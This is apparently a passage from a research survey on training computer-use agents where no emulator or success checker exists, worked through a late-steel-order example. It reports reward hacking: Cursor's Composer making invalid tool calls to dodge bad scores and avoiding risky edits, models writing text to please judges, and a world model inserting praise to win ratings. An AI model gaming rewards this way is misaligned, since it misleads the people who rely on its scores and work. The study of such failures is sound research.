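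The next most common problem was misjudging progress. In one case, the judge had to help find a setting for the number of undo steps. It saw that more scrolling wouldn't reveal the setting but chose to scroll anyway. Other failures came from bad tutorials, clicks in the wrong place and running out of steps.

The conclusion that most of these failures came from the judge's reasoning and few from poor prediction needs some care, because the screens were real and poor prediction could hardly have caused any of the failures. The analysis does show that many failures remained even with correct information about the next few screens, and that the judge often had the information it needed.

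### A trained judge with imperfect predictions

Nguyen and colleagues used real screens and an untrained judge. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested a trained judge with predictions from Code2World, a model that writes code to draw the next phone screen.

They first changed only the judge, keeping the proposed actions and predicted screens fixed. On 3,000 recorded steps in Android apps, the agent's first choice matched the recorded action 43.8 percent of the time. Look-ahead lowered this rate by 1.4 points when a small Qwen model was the judge and raised it by 2.5 points when Claude Opus 4.8 was, so the same predictions can help or harm depending on the judge.

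Tang and colleagues then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to score actions from the goal and the current screen. Training rewarded it for preferring actions that matched the recorded ones. They define the decision value of a world model as the difference its predictions make to an otherwise identical judge:

decision value = result with predictions − result without predictions

The measure was the chance of scoring a matching action above one that doesn't match. The agent's own confidence reached 0.775 and the trained judge reached 0.957. Training the judge with predicted screens as an extra input changed its result by −0.0003 with one set of proposals and +0.0005 with another.

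The judge can't help when none of the proposals is right. At least one of the three matched the recorded action in 56.1 percent of steps, so even a perfect judge could raise the match rate only from 43.8 to 56.1 percent. The trained judge raised it to 50.1 percent, achieving about half of the possible improvement.

The trained judge also helped agents finish whole tasks. On AndroidWorld, it raised the success rates of three agents by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points and beat look-ahead with each of them. The smallest agent succeeded 23.9 percent of the time without a judge, about 28 percent with look-ahead and 35.3 percent with the trained judge. However, the judges used for look-ahead were untrained, so this comparison mostly shows the value of training a judge. The evidence that predictions add nothing comes from the recorded steps.

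Together, the two projects leave one combination untested:

| | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted screens** | Mixed results without a tutorial, no gain with one | No detectable gain in ranking actions |
| **Real screens** | A gain of 3 to 4 points without a tutorial, little with one | Not tested |

A judge trained on real future screens could learn which changes signal progress, and might then benefit much more from seeing those screens. Nguyen and colleagues list the use of untrained judges as one of their study's limitations.

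### Evidence in favour of look-ahead

Several other results from 2026 are more favourable. *Code2World* (2026) reports that its predictions improved Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.5 percent on AndroidWorld, and *MobileDreamer* (2026) reports significant gains on the same test using rough text sketches of the next screen. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), an agent working in Microsoft Office chose better actions after comparing simulated results. The agent's instructions let it ignore predictions that look unreliable, which may limit the damage from bad ones.

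These gains are compatible with Tang and colleagues' argument that such results measure the combined effect of the prediction and the judge. A gain over an agent that takes its first idea could come largely from having a judge compare several ideas.

Tang and colleagues also found that on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks, the smaller of two agents did better with look-ahead (38.9 percent success) than with their trained judge (32.0 percent). The larger agent did better with the trained judge (44.4 percent) than with look-ahead (40.8 percent). On date tasks, the two agents succeeded 85 and 90 percent of the time without help, but never with look-ahead.

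Stronger models may also make better use of foresight. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated household before acting. Most did worse on average with this option, but the GPT-5 models were an exception. Nguyen and colleagues tested only Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

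### Choosing actions and learning from them

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a nearly perfect emulator didn't make up for a weak judge. Better emulators or world models may still help with training. *WM-R1* (2026), for example, reports gains on phone tests from reinforcement learning in which a world model supplied every screen. The foresight experiment didn't examine this use.

Training also lets an agent finish an attempt, which a checker can then score. The judge in the foresight experiment had to predict from at most three more steps whether an action would eventually lead to success. OSWorld and ScienceBoard have checkers, but Nguyen and colleagues used them only to measure the final results.

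If the copies had run every attempt to its end, a reliable checker would have picked a successful one whenever there was one. An agent that completes a task half the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5 percent of the time. A judge that can't recognise a finished task might discard the successful attempt.

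## Double-Helix co-training and other ways to learn with neither signal

Running several copies of an attempt to the end and keeping one that passes requires a copyable system and a checker that can detect success. Much office work has neither, often because it involves another person.

### An order that will arrive late

Suppose a factory has ordered 2,000 steel brackets for delivery on March 12. The supplier emails that a machine has broken down and offers March 26 instead. An agent has to agree on a new date by email and then update the order in the factory's purchasing system. A good buyer would look up how many brackets the factory needs before March 26 and find that it needs 800 by March 20 to keep a production line running. The buyer would then ask for 800 by March 18, accept March 26 for the rest, and split the order into two lines, one for each delivery date.

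The agent can't rehearse this, because a group of eight attempts would mean eight different emails to one salesperson, who would remember the earlier ones. *Computer-Using World Model* describes a similar problem in office software generally, where an agent can't explore alternatives through real execution. If the factory has 50 late orders a month, collecting the two million attempts of a CUA-Gym training run from real cases would take more than 3,000 years.

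The task also can't be fully scored when the agent finishes. A checker could confirm that the dates in the purchasing system match those in the last email, but not whether the supplier would have accepted an earlier date, or whether the agent's tone will make the supplier less willing to do the factory a favour next time. The delivery provides some evidence, but only weeks later, and whether the brackets arrive on time depends on much besides how well the agent negotiated.

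### Learning from pairs of actions

The factory does have records of how its buyers handled earlier delays. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a way to train a validator and an agent together from recordings of this kind:

1. Stop a recorded demonstration at one step, keeping the history up to that point.
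2. Have the agent propose its own action from the same history.
3. Train the validator to prefer the trusted action in the recording to the agent's alternative.
4. Train the agent on the validator's scores.
5. Repeat, with new alternatives from the improved agent.

In the brackets example, a buyer has just read the supplier's email. The buyer opens the production schedule, while the agent would reply that March 26 is fine. The validator learns to score opening the schedule higher than sending that reply. Both actions follow the same history, so the validator can't get the answer right just by learning that some situations are easier than others. The comparison also addresses judges' bias towards fluent behaviour by AI models, because the validator is trained to prefer the buyer's action even if the agent's email is better written than anything the buyer would send.

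A standard formula for learning from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. If the validator gives the trusted action a score of s₁ and the alternative a score of s₂, then

probability that the trusted action is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for the trusted actions.

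Double-Helix sets the reward for a whole attempt to its lowest step score, or a smoothed version of it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, and the 0.1 is for accepting March 26 without checking the schedule. The average is 0.68, but the minimum is 0.1, so careful clicking elsewhere can't make up for the bad decision. However, one scoring mistake can give a good attempt a low reward. If the validator wrongly gives low scores to 2 percent of good steps, and these errors are independent, about 55 percent of perfect 40-step attempts will contain at least one.

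The comparison also assumes that the recorded action is better than the agent's, which isn't always true. The agent might open the schedule from a different menu, or notice something the buyer missed. Such cases become more common as the agent improves, and the validator may then learn to recognise buyers' habits instead of good decisions. The Qwen team had a similar problem with a judge that had to tell nearly perfect predictions from real observations.

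### What the Double-Helix results measure

The abstract reports state-of-the-art precision (the share of passed attempts that are real successes) for the validator on AgentRewardBench. But the benchmark's expert labels contain errors. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, and the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts, the true share of wrong labels could be from about 14 to 44 percent. A validator that passes such attempts is scored as correct, so its measured precision will be too high.

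The 7-billion-parameter agent is described as competitive on ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and Mind2Web. The two ScreenSpot tests measure whether a model can find the right item on a screen, and Mind2Web measures whether it can predict the next action in a recorded web task. None of the three requires a model to finish a task in running software, so these results don't show that the agent would handle the late order better.

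Double-Helix still needs checkers and live environments in some cases. Its trusted actions can include steps filtered by a checker, which somebody has to have written. Scoring a whole new attempt requires something that responds to the agent's actions. A recorded email thread, for example, contains the salesperson's reply to the buyer's message, but not the reply to a message the agent would have sent instead.

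There are good reasons to train the validator alongside the agent. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that, in general, a validator trained only on records made under a perfect validator may need far more examples, because its own mistakes change what the agent does next. But the proof assumes that correct labels are available during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) credits WebRL with reducing reward hacking by training its reward model on the agent's own attempts. It also lists keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

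Training both can also go wrong. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and compare its own solutions. The paper warns that if the model practises comparing two incorrect solutions, it may start to produce empty or obviously wrong answers, because these are easy to judge. Double-Helix has some protection because each pair includes an action from a trusted source. But the factory lacks the test cases that *V₁* used to identify correct solutions.

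### Imitating people

The simplest way to use a buyer's recordings is to train the agent to copy them, which doesn't require a validator. Recordings with exact clicks and keystrokes are scarce, but the internet has many videos of people using software.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recovered the missing actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model finds when each action happened, such as a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Another works out the details, such as where the click landed or what the person typed. GPT-5 then writes a short reason for each action, using the screens before and after it and the narrator's words. This produced 1.52 million steps.

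A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the videos and then on human demonstrations with recorded actions solved 15.8 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3 percent for the same model trained only on the demonstrations. The difference is about 24 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. With half the videos, the model solved 13.3 percent. All three scores are very low by late-2026 standards.

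The recovered actions were often wrong. The first model found about 70 percent of the actions in a test set but only 8 percent of the individual key presses, which barely change the picture. People reviewed 500 actions from new videos and found the details right in 66 percent. Lu and colleagues therefore trained on the videos first and the clean demonstrations afterwards. They also needed recordings with exact clicks and keystrokes to train the models that recover actions from the videos, so the method reduces but doesn't remove the need for such recordings.

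*Watch and Learn* (2025) also recovers actions from web videos. Giving them to existing agents as examples raised OSWorld scores by up to 3 points, without training.

A small number of good demonstrations can improve an agent substantially. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest alternative actions for the steps in 312 human demonstrations. Training a model on the result raised its score on a Windows test by 141 percent, to 10 percent above Claude's. Both figures are relative, not percentage points.

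No YouTube tutorial covers the factory's private purchasing system, so the factory would have to record its own staff. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) describes software that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on the work computers of Meta's US employees, in designated applications and websites. Meta aims to improve its own models at basic skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

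The main objection to imitation is that it treats whatever the person did as correct. If buyers habitually accept the first date a supplier offers, the agent will too. Recordings of competent people also contain few mistakes, so an agent that opens the wrong order may not have learned to recover. The recording may also leave out the reason for a decision, for example if the buyer learned about the March 20 deadline in a phone call.

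### Scoring actions without carrying them out

An agent can learn from situations it has reached itself if a judge scores each step. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent work on live websites once and saves every situation it reaches. The agent then proposes several actions for each situation, and a judge scores each one 1 or 0. The judge sees the task, the earlier actions, and the current screenshot with a mark where the click would land. Training compares the proposals by the usual group method. The agent never carries out the proposals, so the websites don't have to be reset.

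This partly solves the rehearsal problem in the brackets example. The agent could draft eight replies to the supplier's email, and the judge could score them all before anyone sends one.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen models for ten rounds, with 256 web tasks in each. They compared the method with imitation of the agent's own successes, and with step rewards that require an action to match one from a successful attempt. These are the success rates on live websites:

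| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Rewards for matching actions | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
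| Rewards for matching actions | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA's clearest lead is on WebVoyager, which was also the basis for the practice tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a test of 72 tasks, so the leads over matching rewards there are only five and four tasks. The two methods score about the same on Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5 graded all the attempts, so these scores include its grading errors.

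Most of the lead on WebVoyager seems to come from learning from failed attempts. When He and colleagues limited the smaller model to situations from successful attempts, it scored 36.6 or 36.8 percent with the judge's rewards, depending on the judge, and 34.7 percent with matching rewards. The full method, which also used failed attempts, reached 42.4 percent. A failed attempt can still contain many situations worth practising, but matching rewards can't use them because there is no correct action to match.

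The judge never sees what an action leads to. This matters little when judging whether a click lands on the right button, but much more when judging an email, whose value depends on how the salesperson responds. The judge might rank a polite request for March 12 above a request for 800 brackets by March 18, even though a supplier with a broken machine can grant only the second. Rosset and colleagues also found, throughout the development of the Universal Verifier, that judges agree with people less often about process than about outcomes.

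He and colleagues argue that training tolerates the judge's errors because it combines many verdicts. This is true if the errors are random or the judge is slightly too generous to every proposal. But if the judge always prefers the polite request, more verdicts only reinforce that bias.

PRO-CUA also needs a live system to collect situations, and it makes the agent act more randomly to vary them. That is acceptable when the tasks mostly involve looking things up, but in the factory's purchasing system a random click could cancel an order. The factory could instead use situations from its buyers' recordings, but then the agent would again have little practice recovering from its own mistakes.

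### Asking people which attempt is better

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they can't define success. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a site where users write a task and watch two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual machines. They then vote for the better attempt and say whether each was correct. After filtering, the project had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

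The Arena turns votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points and GPT-4.1 had 837, so the model predicts that users would prefer Claude to GPT-4.1 about 87 percent of the time.

The votes were fairly consistent. When three people labelled the same 100 attempts, their agreement was 0.72 on preferences and 0.78 on correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Users preferred an agent mainly because its work was correct, but they sometimes chose one that had failed if it understood the request, made progress or corrected its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

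This kind of feedback partly suits the late order, because an experienced buyer could rank two draft emails immediately, without waiting for the brackets. The buyer could also value things a checker would miss, such as tone or a sensible question about the production schedule.

But a vote records which attempt looked better, so an agent trained on votes could learn to look competent. Its emails might become more confident and courteous without getting earlier dates. Voting is also too slow to score every attempt in a large training run, so a developer would have to train a judge to predict the votes, and that judge would add its own errors. The Arena used the votes to rank agents, not to train them. It also relied on virtual machines that could start both agents from the same state, and the factory has no such copy of its supplier.

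### Learning while people use the agent

A company can also collect feedback after it releases an agent. The best-documented case is Composer, the coding agent in Cursor's programming software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it.

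In a comparison between groups of users, the updated model's edits remained in the users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest and were reported by the company that sells the product, but they come from real work and don't depend on an AI judge's assessment of that work.

Real users didn't prevent reward hacking. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less and less.

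An agent that negotiates with suppliers could develop the same habit. If a late delivery counts against it but asking the buyer a question doesn't, it can improve its score by passing every difficult order back to the buyer. The factory would need to reward completed negotiations as well, or count how often the agent asks for help.

Cursor also has far more data than the factory ever will. If 80 percent of edits normally remain in the code, detecting a rise of 2.28 percent would take roughly 4,000 cases in each of two groups. At 50 late orders a month, the factory would need about 13 years to detect a rise that large. Cursor's feedback usually arrives within an hour, compared with weeks for the brackets. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

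*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found the same pattern in other industries. Companies more often deploy reinforcement learning where decisions repeat and feedback is frequent, and they restrict it to a small part of a larger system. The survey also found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

Written corrections could make each case more useful. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns from whatever follows an action, including a user's reply or a change on the screen. It extracts both a score and advice about what the agent should have done. If a buyer writes "check the production schedule before you accept a date," the agent learns more than it would from a score of 0. However, the buyer has to notice the mistake, ideally before the email is sent.

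### Practising on tasks that have checkers

The factory could instead use an agent trained elsewhere and hope its skills carry over, as some certainly should. An agent trained on CUA-Gym's mock applications has practised finding records, changing fields and saving, all of which the late order requires. WildAWM's agent had to find an owner's approval in an old chat thread before choosing a product, which resembles looking up the March 20 deadline.

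Scores on tasks with checkers don't always predict how agents do on users' own requests, though. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as use the screen, scored 60.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, but users in the Arena judged 41.8 percent of its attempts correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower on OSWorld-Verified, at 43.9 percent, but higher in the Arena, at 52.0 percent. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The Arena's researchers attribute CoAct-1's lower score there to vague requests and to its tendency to write code for tasks that were easier to do on the screen.

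Wei and colleagues also found that open-source models scored far lower on OpenComputer's tasks than on OSWorld-Verified, although both use checkers. The ability to judge work may transfer a little better than the ability to do it, but the evidence is limited. The judge that Wang and colleagues trained for VeriCUA got somewhat better at judging work on phones but hardly any better on websites.

The parts of the late order that resemble practice tasks are also the parts a checker could score. An agent can't learn from a spreadsheet exercise how hard to press a supplier whose machine has broken. A developer could therefore train the agent on record-keeping in mock applications and leave the terms of the deal to a human buyer. This is probably the safest arrangement today, although a person still has to do the hardest part.

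### A simulated supplier and an AI judge

A more ambitious proposal is to use models in place of the missing emulator and validator. One model plays the supplier and predicts the purchasing system's screens, as Qwen-AgentWorld does for other software. A judge then scores the finished negotiation, as in ACuRL. The agent can repeat the negotiation any number of times.

*Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) describes tools for this kind of training at Prime Intellect, a company that sells training services. The company builds simulators from records of deployed agents and keeps comparing them with the real system. Judges review the attempts afterwards, when mistakes are easier to see, and several models may vote on whether a step was wrong.

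The supplier is harder to simulate than the purchasing system. Jackson and colleagues consider modelling the user the hardest part of reproducing Composer's working conditions. The most encouraging evidence comes from *SimGym* (2026), from Shopify, which uses records of real visits to simulate how shoppers as a group will respond to a change in an online shop. Its predictions matched real outcomes better than earlier methods did, and took less than an hour instead of weeks. But errors about individual shoppers can cancel out in an average, whereas the late order depends on how one salesperson answers one email.

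The judge is supposed to catch the simulator's mistakes, but it will often miss them if both models make the same ones. Suppose the agent threatens to cancel the whole order unless all 2,000 brackets arrive on March 12. The simulated supplier gives in, because firm emails often succeed in the text it learned from. The judge learned from similar text and approves. But the real supplier can't repair its machine any faster, and the factory loses the order.

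Let w be the chance that the simulated supplier accepts an unsound reply, j the chance that the judge approves of one, and r the correlation between the two errors. The chance that both happen is

wj + r√(w(1 − w)j(1 − j))

Suppose w and j are both 10 percent, and 10 of every 100 replies are sound and earn a reward. If the errors are independent (r = 0), both happen for 1 percent of the 90 unsound replies, so about one unsound reply is rewarded for every ten sound ones. If r is 0.5, both happen for 5.5 percent, or about five replies, and unsound replies make up a third of everything rewarded. If training makes all the rewarded replies more common by the same factor, the agent will end up with a perfect score and give an unsound reply in about a third of negotiations.

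Unlike a random mistake, a shared one earns a reward every time the agent repeats it. Training makes any rewarded reply more common, even one that began as a rare accident, so the agent can learn shared mistakes without deliberately searching for them.

### Evidence on shared errors

Several results suggest that this danger is real. The judges in the OSReward test tended to fail on the same attempts, so agreement among several models, as in Brown's proposal, is weaker evidence than it seems. A simulator and a judge also failed together when the Qwen team's world model learned to get higher ratings from its judge by inserting praise, although the team was training the simulator, not an agent.

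Agents and language models also learn to exploit judges without a simulator, as agents apparently did with CUAJudge in Wan and colleagues' experiment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in early tests that language models trained on judges' scores tended to write text designed to win high scores, so the researchers had to add a rule and other safeguards.

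Other results are more reassuring. PRO-CUA's smaller agent did about as well with a judge of its own size from the same Qwen family (36.6 percent) as with GPT-5-mini (36.8 percent). If errors shared by similar models were ruining the training, the agent should have done worse with the Qwen judge. But those agents worked on real websites, so only the judge could be wrong about the current screen. Agents trained inside Qwen-AgentWorld also improved on outside tests, even when their success was judged from the simulated record, but the tasks were familiar ones that a general model is likely to simulate well.

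None of these experiments measured how often a simulator and a judge are wrong about the same action. The factory could start to measure this with its old email threads. Suppose it has 200 with known outcomes, the simulator mispredicts the supplier's answer in 40, and the judge misjudges the result in 30. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 threads, so an overlap of 20 would be a clear warning. But old threads contain only messages that buyers chose to send. An agent in training will try other messages, and the most important errors may involve those.

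Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap, but it can't supply information that neither model has. No general model has data on how long this supplier's repair will take, or on the exception the salesperson has already made for the factory this year.

A better safeguard is to keep the deciding facts in ordinary code, as the Qwen team did in its fictional search worlds. Brown also notes that a developer who controls a simulator can "plant the answer" in it. For the late order, the code could store the supplier's limits: 800 brackets by March 18, the rest by March 24, and no earlier date at any price. A language model would write the supplier's emails, but the code would reject any agreement outside those limits, so the threat to cancel would fail in every attempt, however persuasive the judge found it. A checker could then compare the agreed dates with the best available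 ones and with the dates in a mock purchasing system.

This would give part of the negotiation an emulator and a checker. The factory would still have to choose realistic limits, perhaps from suppliers' past delivery dates, and an agent trained on unrealistic limits could learn to push too hard or give in too soon. A judge or a buyer would still have to assess tone, because delivery records don't show how the salesperson felt about the emails.
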